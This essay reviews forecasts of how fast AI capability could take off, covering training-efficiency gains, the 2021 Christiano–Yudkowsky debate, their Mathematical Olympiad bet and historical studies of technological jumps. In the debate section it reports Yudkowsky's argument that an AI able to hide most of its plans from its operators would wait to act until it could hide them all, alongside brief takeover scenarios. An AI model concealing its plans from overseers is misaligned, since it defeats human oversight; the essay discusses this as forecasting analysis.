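A comparison that starts after the arrival of the transformer leaves out the largest step. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost of reaching that level has fallen by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months. Byrnes offers a rough division of the saving:

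- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from engineering that makes fuller use of the hardware
- 8 times from better training data

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit the total. He did not measure them separately.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the large share of progress he attributes to data by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Progress was uneven from one release to the next. The Pile, a dataset that added scientific papers, code and legal documents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests mostly used ordinary English prose.

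Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure for many model changes, which mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. If so, better algorithms let developers keep using more compute, and the two were not independent causes of smooth progress.

One commenter on Byrnes's review objected that Gundlach and his colleagues had not tested many techniques used in recent Chinese models, including an optimiser that the commenter credited with a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period to mid-2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from 3–5 times to about 10 times. Another commenter argued that Byrnes should also count reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain,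 since it lets a much smaller model match a larger one that lacks it.

Language models benefited from a stream of smaller improvements, as other fields have. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they tended to be fairly smooth when measured over years. Grace cautioned that fields with good records may also be the ones that improve fastest. Even so, her study makes it hard to attribute steady, small improvements to pretraining alone.

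### When a method's advantage grows with scale

A method whose advantage grows with compute can produce smooth or abrupt progress, depending on when people find it. If they find it when their computers are only just large enough for it to beat the old method, it starts with a small lead that widens as compute grows. If they find it much later, it has a big lead from its first large training run. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would yield a threefold gain today but a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later, when more compute was available.

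A hundredfold gain in compute efficiency equals only a little over three years of growth in compute at the recent rate. Matching ten years of growth would take a gain of more than a millionfold, and no single step in the record of language models comes close to that. A new paradigm could produce a gain that large only if it improved compute efficiency far more than the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM.

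Dependence on scale can also delay the gains from a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would bring limited gains at first, and the rest would arrive as developers bought more chips. This limit would keep progress gradual even if AI systems had taken over the research, but not if a new method could run at full strength on existing data centres.

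## The 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky read the essay in which Christiano had proposed his test for a slow takeoff, and wrote objections as he read. Christiano replied in a chat, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the exchange as a transcript. The argument continued until late November, and several other researchers joined in.

Each man thought he was predicting that AI would develop the way technologies usually do. Christiano had in mind computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was treating nuclear weapons as the typical case. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was generalising from mature manufacturing, where many small improvements add up to steady growth, and he thought big moments in the history of technology are rarely like that.

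Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano expected years of visible upheaval first, but he gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff too fast to pass his test, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky described.

### Cheap gains and worse versions

Christiano argues that if something is obviously valuable, many people will compete to make it, by many different routes. They find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are small compared with what the field has already achieved. Individual projects still improve suddenly, for instance when someone corrects a training setting and a system that didn't work begins to. But the leading projects have usually made those corrections already, so the best available performance rises steadily.

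Large jumps should therefore happen mostly where few people have tried. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to computer Go passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and that the figure would reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. He thought that by then nobody would be able to repeat AlphaGo's leap.

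He also argues that a worse version comes before a good one. Earlier systems could do practically the same things as the first world-changing AI, but less well, and competition gives people a reason to build and use them. If some sum of money buys an AI that could take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, should have bought one that could transform the world and earn enormous profits.

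Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He guessed that the time an AI system would need to make itself overwhelmingly powerful without human help halves every year. Two years is nearly 9,000 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so on his guess an AI that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours. The slower system would finish long before the faster one existed.

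Christiano still expected progress to speed up once AI took over the research. He imagined AI output doubling every year for several years, then in six months, then in three. But he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the acceleration would start from roughly the human pace. He saw no reason why AI systems would contribute almost nothing until they could double their abilities in seconds.

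### Inventions that do nothing until they work

Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful technology has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that contained most of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have not come close to travelling a tenth of the way to the Moon.

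Yudkowsky's sharpest example was the first nuclear pile to reach criticality, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. In a pile, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, some of which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, a single neutron starts a chain that dies out after about 1,000 in total. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky remarked that an almost critical pile did exist an hour before the critical one. He thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, beyond which improvements would keep leading to further improvements instead of petering out.

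The arithmetic of the pile supports only part of this. Growth continues if the multiplication factor is above one, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI research took a month, a factor of 1.001 would double output in about 58 years. For an explosion, the factor must rise well above one soon after passing it, or the generations must be very short. Yudkowsky thought people would raise the factor themselves by giving an exciting prototype a hundred times more computing power, which is plausible if they have the computers to spare.

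Yudkowsky also saw thresholds outside the technology. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting, so a small gain in skill could completely change its behaviour. Regulation could create a similar threshold in the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He expected such barriers to keep limiting weaker AI until some system was powerful enough to bypass them.

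In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano addressed the historical examples. He said the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered. Few people worked on flying machines because the early ones weren't important, and an industry formed as they improved. Air travel therefore became important gradually, even though the first aeroplane flight was sudden.

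Christiano found the atomic bomb harder to dismiss, and called it the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for roughly 35% of the world's munitions spending. After a few more years and a few tens of billions more, nuclear weapons were significantly, but not wildly, more destructive than conventional ones for the same cost. Yudkowsky replied that someone can surely find a graph on which even the bomb looks like business as usual, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry.

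Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected for being good at science or engineering, whereas people designing AI will select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky objected that this explains why AI might differ from the human case but doesn't show that it will. The human brain, he argued, proves that a fairly small design change can open up an enormous range of new abilities, and AI researchers might stumble on such a change too. He seems right about that. But the brain is a single case, and evolution couldn't copy a rival's success or raise money to pursue it, so the case is weak evidence of how long the intermediate stages would last in a competitive industry.

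### Which fields are crowded enough

The competition argument works only if people are already competing on the technology that matters. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something that people could know but few do. He argued that Christiano could be right only if the path to AGI contained no large secrets, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from parts of large fields where few people work. Before 1903, for example, governments and companies spent a great deal on transport but very little on anything like the Wright brothers' Flyer.

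Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to this question in November, after Yudkowsky took a paper on a game-playing program called EfficientZero to refute Christiano's view, then withdrew the claim when the gain looked ordinary. Christiano agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming out of mainstream work. He described learning Atari games from very little play as a neglected area and the language models and computer vision of 2021 as much more crowded ones, and he expected anything close to transforming the world to be far more crowded still. Even the language models of 2021 attracted between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the effort that went into semiconductors, so in his view the industry had to grow a great deal before his argument applied in full.

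Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over machine translation as an example. Yudkowsky guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, mostly by applying known techniques to new languages. He thought GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that much better translation must be within reach, and that people could fail to notice this for a long time. Christiano asked why, if an overlooked idea had a 50% chance of being behind the most important technology in history, it should have less than a 10% chance of disrupting an ordinary one such as Google's translation service.

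Yudkowsky suggested that an early form of general AI might lose to specialised systems at every profitable task, and so attract little money until very late. His best argument for this was an analogy with cheetahs. For millions of years the ancestors of humans were slower than cheetahs. An investor who wanted faster animals would have copied some features of falcons and ignored the apes, since a modest amount of general intelligence doesn't help much with running. Humans beat cheetahs only once they could build cars, and by then they already dominated the planet.

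Christiano thought the analogy compared the wrong jobs. He argued that a mediocre general AI could attract investment by helping people design robots, chips and other AI systems, even if it wasn't the best factory robot. He expected this help to be extremely valuable years before AI could take over the world. His expectation has since held for language models, which programmers paid for while they still made frequent mistakes. Another kind of AI might not be useful so early, because language models' early usefulness owes a good deal to imitating human text.

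Competition doesn't always remove a lead. Yudkowsky pointed to the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia, each well ahead of its rivals in an industry with billions of dollars at stake. Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold its processors at about ten times their cost, and he expected rivals to reduce that margin. Five years later, Nvidia was still the leading supplier of AI chips. This weakens the claim that competition in a lucrative market quickly eliminates every lead, although a company can stay far ahead for years without any sudden jump in the technology.

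A commenter on the November transcript also questioned where a field begins and ends. When the Wright brothers began, flight was a fairly crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but powered heavier-than-air flight was not. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano could say that the new technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano answered by defining fields by their goals. He said he would be surprised if a neglected technology rapidly overtook the best existing ones at anything people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money.

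This makes his claim testable, but it assumes that the new technology proves useful for goals people already pursue. Yudkowsky had suggested in September that the decisive technology might not make much difference to existing tasks at first, but improve much faster on others that few people were paying attention to.

### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI, and was annoyed that Yudkowsky cited past surprises as support for his view without predicting what would come next. They spent hours looking for predictions they disagreed on and found very few.

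One reason is that their views predict much the same thing for most ordinary years. Both men extrapolate existing trends when they can. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Nobody could collect on a bet after the event that would most clearly prove Yudkowsky right.

Revenue would have been the natural thing to measure, since it shows what people value across very different uses. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to hold back revenue even from a very powerful system, so he wasn't predicting a sudden jump in it. They considered the income from Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano suggested that it would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be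 very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He was willing to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's particular path. Christiano wouldn't accept that, because only a big upward jump, not low revenue, would count against his view. AI coding tools have in fact grown much faster than he suggested.

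Yudkowsky, in turn, complained that whenever he named a surprising result, Christiano could answer that too few people had been working on the problem for his view to apply. Christiano replied that he never gave such events a probability of zero. If he gives each of ten surprises a 10% chance, he should expect about one to happen, and Yudkowsky's forecasts are better only if he gave that one a higher probability without also expecting many surprises that never came.

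They also disagreed about what to measure. In the comments on the September transcript, Matthew Barnett noted that GPT-3's score on a standard test of text prediction was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern answered that GPT-3 was important because of what it could suddenly do, such as pick up a new task from a few examples, and not because of that score. Nobody, he added, had worked out beforehand which score would bring which ability. Yudkowsky likewise argued that people can learn little of what they want to know from a smooth curve until someone has found where on it the important events fall.

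Christiano said he was equally happy to forecast revenue, jobs or performance on practical tasks, and asked Yudkowsky to name any measure he preferred. That is a fair response to the charge of choosing a convenient graph, but it doesn't fully answer Gwern's point that people may not think to measure the important abilities until they appear.

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that it would look much more like Christiano's view coming true if AI spread widely enough to make the world economy grow by 10% in a year, which has not happened.

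### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In the comments under the September transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one dated forecast on which they really disagreed, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six hard problems, usually by writing proofs. Christiano at first put the chance at about 1% by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16% by the end of 2025. He thought that theorem-proving had attracted too little effort and might be held back by one missing trick.

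Christiano then looked through past contests and found that four solved problems had sometimes been enough for gold. He raised his figure to 8%, roughly the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time. In early 2022 he restated the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, lists the two men's probabilities as under 8% and over 16%, for a system built before the contest and working within its time limits. Neither man cared whether the program was open source, which the published rules of a separate AI challenge required. According to one commenter on the market, Christiano also said he would concede if an AI won gold, whether it worked in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer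 can check.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Neither solved problem six, the hardest that year by Christiano's definition. Yudkowsky won on the terms as listed on the market.

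Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Their developers had trained them heavily with reinforcement learning and let them use a lot of computation before answering, and DeepMind's model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard with a method that required people to translate the problems into a formal language and took days to produce some of the proofs.

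Both men knew that the bet was weak evidence and that a firm verdict would take many such bets. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this evidence alone. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only about 10% in Christiano's favour.

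Christiano had nevertheless said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that progress depends more on where people direct their effort than on gradual scaling. The size of his error supports this. His median guess in 2021 was that in five years AI would solve about 10% of the problems proposed for the contest, excluding geometry and one common kind of inequality. He had made his forecasts by extending roughly straight lines through results like those of GPT-f, an early theorem-proving language model from OpenAI. A different way of training language models then exceeded that trend.

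In other ways the result looks more like Christiano's picture. Silver came before gold, two of the best-funded companies reached gold within days of each other, and no neglected group surprised them both. The achievement also didn't give either company a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The result shows that a change of method can make a forecast based on the old method's trend wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will pass from harmless to overwhelming in one step.

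### Which of Christiano's reasons depend on pretraining

Some of Christiano's confidence in 2021 came from language models. He expected coding assistants to improve smoothly because the underlying models got better each time developers doubled the models' size, and because the first version was almost useless. He also observed that each change to a network's design mattered less than the one before, as happens when a field matures. Neither observation would carry over to a new paradigm, where early design changes could matter a lot again.

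Christiano may also have underestimated the gains from past changes of design. He guessed that a well-maintained LSTM would need about three times as much compute to match a transformer, well below the gaps that Gundlach and his colleagues later found. This doesn't support the idea of a huge jump, but it suggests caution about his expectation that a new method's advantage will be small.

The competition and worse-version arguments don't involve text prediction. Christiano said he would generally expect the same pattern if some other technology replaced deep learning. When a lot of money is at stake, people notice a new method's promise and invest heavily in it while it is still worse than the old one. Observers therefore see two continuous curves approaching each other and can estimate when they will cross. He thought solar power, digital computers and deep learning had all followed this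 pattern.

The commenter who had raised the problem of boundaries was only partly reassured. If a new technology takes time to get from idea to product, progress may be predictable over the next year but not over the next decade, because the idea could appear at any point. The commenter also doubted that an AI has to become a polished product before it is dangerous, since an unaligned system could skip the years of work needed to make software convenient and legal to sell.

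Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the argument at a more basic level in another discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He didn't see why the small effects of most innovations should be evidence about whether there is an algorithm, quite different from current ones, that can do science as well as people can without much computing power. They are weak evidence, since they show how rarely people find something of that kind. But no amount of steady progress with one method can show that the algorithm doesn't exist.

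Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that systems built from large stacks of transformers follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano described, but that "matters are different" for systems like MuZero. In November he sketched a scenario that began with a training technique that looked like a 20% improvement on existing measures. The technique mattered mainly because it let another project's AI keep learning as it went along, which had not worked at all before. Yudkowsky never claimed that language models would improve abruptly, so the smooth gains from pretraining since then are what both men would have expected and do little to refute him.

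Christiano's case can thus hold through a change of paradigm, but it is stronger the more effort goes into the new method while it is still weak. If the big AI companies develop the method alongside their language models and use it early, they will make the easy improvements one at a time, much as he describes. His case is weaker if the method loses to language models at every commercial task, because the better language models become, the more capable the method must be before anyone has a commercial reason to switch. Christiano would answer that investors fund promising methods before they outperform existing ones, and that by then they will be spending far more on such alternatives than the whole world spent on language models in 2021.

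## How often technologies jump when one method replaces another

Christiano and Yudkowsky both claimed that their expectations matched how technologies usually develop, but each argued from a few famous inventions. AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), which covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then studied the cases for which they could find data. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

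Ten events produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Of another 53 events, five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 departed from trends so short, noisy or patchy that the departure wasn't remarkable. These are the latest figures, and they match the December 2020 update of AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014). Older pages have lower counts. For example, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions only about five verified jumps of more than ten years.

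| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egyptians began building colossal stone pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer pursued a very ambitious design |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
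| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable followed the failed first one |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Engineers adopted a new theory of bridge design |
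| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | Nuclear energy replaced chemical energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Ceramics replaced metal alloys |

The sizes of some of these jumps depend heavily on the assumed trend. British warships were increasing in size at a growing rate before 1858, and extending that curve puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

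Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a century. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound on how often technological trends jump, because its researchers looked for trends that were likely to. They also studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed a few jumps. Such jumps happened about once per thousand years of a trend. Even so, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but later decided that her team hadn't been very good at searching for them.

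### Two jumps worked through

Engineers can compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of each. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s scored just under 2. That is about two doublings in 1,100 years, or one every 550 years. The nuclear bomb that destroyed Nagasaki scored about 4,500, a further 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years using more exact figures. The jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress with a straight-line trend, or with an exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder.

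The cost of the same explosive energy hardly improved at first. AI Impacts estimates these costs per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs built by 1946, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs built by 1946, including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| A US plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

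The figures are rough, and the comparison somewhat favors conventional explosives, since the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb. But they show no sudden fall in cost in 1945. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people in a city, and finds that the wartime bombs were roughly competitive with firebombing once the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over them. By 1950, nuclear bombs were about ten times cheaper. The new method therefore began near the level of the old one and then improved much faster, which still left military planners only about five years to adjust.

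The superconducting record is closer to a simple case of one method replacing another. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 it reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the year that had passed gives the 140 years reported in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The jump counts as large by this measure but only as substantial on a logarithmic scale, where the record had been doubling about every 25 years and the jump equals about 34 years of progress.

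The first of the new ceramics appeared in 1986 and superconducted up to 35 kelvin, only a little higher than the best alloys. It surprised physicists mainly because they thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. This was the weak early version that Christiano would have predicted, but it gave people about a year's notice.

The record rose quickly afterwards, by 5.7 kelvin a year according to AI Impacts, and passed 130 kelvin by 1993. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record for materials at ordinary pressure, about 133 kelvin, then stood for more than 30 years. Extrapolating the old rate in 1985 or the new rate in 1993 would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

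### Sempere's sample of fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed to AI Impacts' investigation, tried to avoid choosing technologies because they had jumped. He took 50 from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' own sample.

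One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that even this might be too high for a single technology. Some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies and so have more chances to contain a jump. The researcher added that AI may also be a broad category, in which case the higher rate is the right one to use. Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories (29%) than in the narrow ones (10%). With only 21 broad categories and 29 narrow ones, this is weak evidence either way.

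Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with areas that AI Impacts had studied. He found a big discontinuity in seven of them and a possible medium one in the eighth, while AI Impacts found robust jumps in three. That fits his guess that closer study would remove most of his big discontinuities. But his method depends heavily on judgement. For instance, he counted the Wright brothers' flight as a big discontinuity, but another participant in the discussion called it a rise from zero that had little effect on anything people cared about at the time.

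### What caused the jumps

Five of the ten large jumps came from a new physical way of doing something: the first telegraph cable, the transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, the missile and the ceramic superconductor. Even among these five, the reasons for the jump differ.

Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosives' energy per kilogram to this difference, not to the chain reaction that features in Yudkowsky's argument. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, makes the related point that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a nuclear pile reaching criticality, which is a separate event from the jump in the power of explosives. The jump therefore doesn't support his claim about the pile, although both events happened in the same few years.

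Aircraft and rockets had been improving gradually for years before they could cross the Atlantic and set records for it. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a substantial jump. But aircraft took another 16 years to gain the 1,600 miles of range they needed, and they became much faster in the meantime. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed non-stop, they went about four times as fast as the record liner.

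The missile could not have crossed the ocean without producing a jump in speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series flew at 288 knots. People who followed only the transatlantic record would have had no warning, but Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and would eventually be fast enough to reach another continent.

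A new way of building AI could follow the same pattern. It might improve steadily while a missing ability, such as working reliably for long enough, keeps it out of commercial use, and then overtake existing systems on many tasks at once when it gains that ability. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that an early general AI might lose to specialised systems at every profitable task. The history of flight shows that such a jump can happen with a technology that many people are working on. Observers could also track the new method's progress before it becomes commercially useful.

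The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on the atomic bomb over a few years. That spending could also explain the jump, but AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. Physicists began to think a bomb was plausible only around 1939, and after that there was little reason to spend small amounts each year, because the project needed a huge sum to succeed at all. If so, a late discovery in physics led to both the spending and the jump.

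Heavy spending can also produce a jump without such a discovery, as it did with the *Great Eastern*. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. He could beat the record by so much because other shipbuilders had no good reason to build anything so big. The ship's holds were never full, and it ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

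The Paris Gun set its altitude record almost by accident. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record AI Impacts could find was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly, but it could frighten Parisians from far away. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. Similarly, few people seem to have competed to build tall structures, since nobody built one taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

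AI Impacts found jumps mostly in features, such as a ship's size, rather than in measures closer to the purpose of an activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Of 16 trends in product features, 11 had at least one jump of more than a century of progress, robust or not. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its job had one, and neither did any of the three that tried to capture overall value, including costs. Grace cautions that these last three were hard to measure and that jumps could have escaped notice.

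AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers an explanation that resembles Christiano's argument about competition. People search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, so those measures improve steadily if there are many small improvements to find. The bomb fits this well, because the jump occurred in the weight of explosives, which armies cared about less than the cost of destruction.

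### How often a new method moves the main measure

New methods caused about half of the ten large jumps. We can't infer from this how often new methods cause jumps, because it leaves out the new methods that caused none. AI Impacts argues that people replace one kind of system with another fairly often, so if large jumps are rare, replacement can't usually produce them. Nobody seems to have counted replacements in a random sample of technologies, but we can make a rough tally from AI Impacts' cases.

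| Old and new method | Measure | Jump at the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ships to telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short transatlantic message | 2,085 years |
| Ships to aircraft, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Aircraft to missiles, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| Alloys to ceramics, 1986–87 | Warmest superconductor | 140 years |
| Chemical to nuclear explosives, 1945 | Explosive energy per dollar | No clear gain |
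| Earlier drugs to penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | None above ten years |
| Copper to optical fibre, 1980s | Transatlantic bandwidth | None above ten years |
| Propellers to jets, 1940s | Airspeed record | None above ten years |
| Wheel-driven to jet-propelled cars, 1960s | Land speed record | None above ten years on the long trend |
| Hand copying to printing, 15th century | Books produced | No robust jump |
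| Earlier cotton gins to Whitney's, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years, not robust |

Four of the eleven changes produced a robust jump of more than a century. The true rate is probably lower, since people suggested most of these cases because they looked like jumps. Three of the four jumps also involve crossing the same ocean, which sets an unusually sharp threshold on range.

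The number of large jumps also depends on the measure. If the table gave explosive energy per kilogram instead of per dollar, nuclear weapons would be a fifth. The first transatlantic telegraph cable is an even better example. Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts points out that it cut the delay in transatlantic communication more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was switched on. But it took about 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a 140-character message would take about four hours, roughly fifty times faster than a nine-day voyage, but anything longer than about 1,400 words would arrive sooner by ship. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much a medium can carry and how far.

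Korzekwa used the telegraph example to object to people changing the measure halfway through an argument, which he calls "reference class tennis". His objection applies to both sides of the takeoff debate. For AI, the measure should be something like the ability to do a wide range of useful work, which is more like the nine trends in performance and value than the altitude of a shell. None of the nine had a jump of more than a century of progress, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of all such trends had jumps that large, a random sample of nine would contain none about 8% of the time.

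New methods seem to change the rate of progress more reliably than they cause jumps. After the invention of printing, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, when it began rising by 164 each year. Grace counted sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump on some measure of AI ability would be a reason to expect unusually fast progress afterwards, at least for a while.

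### Trends that last longer than the methods beneath them

Some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from changes of method. They think progress toward a goal follows a long-run trend that isn't disturbed when one method replaces another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised this argument for computers, claiming that calculations per dollar kept growing exponentially as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

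In the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 data on the cost of computing, progress per dollar hardly changed around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors already in use, and their advantages emerged over decades of further work. But Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. Progress was far faster afterwards, and this exponential growth has continued for about eighty years, through several more changes of hardware.

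Telecommunications is the clearest example in AI Impacts' collection of progress staying smooth through changes of method. The product of bandwidth and distance grew smoothly as engineers moved from telegraph wires to telephone cables, radio links and optical fibre.

The usual explanation is that each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly while few people understand it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its physical limits. The next technology starts out worse, overtakes the old one as the old one's progress slows, and ends up better. A series of these curves can combine into a nearly steady trend. Christiano expects a successor to deep learning to follow this pattern too.

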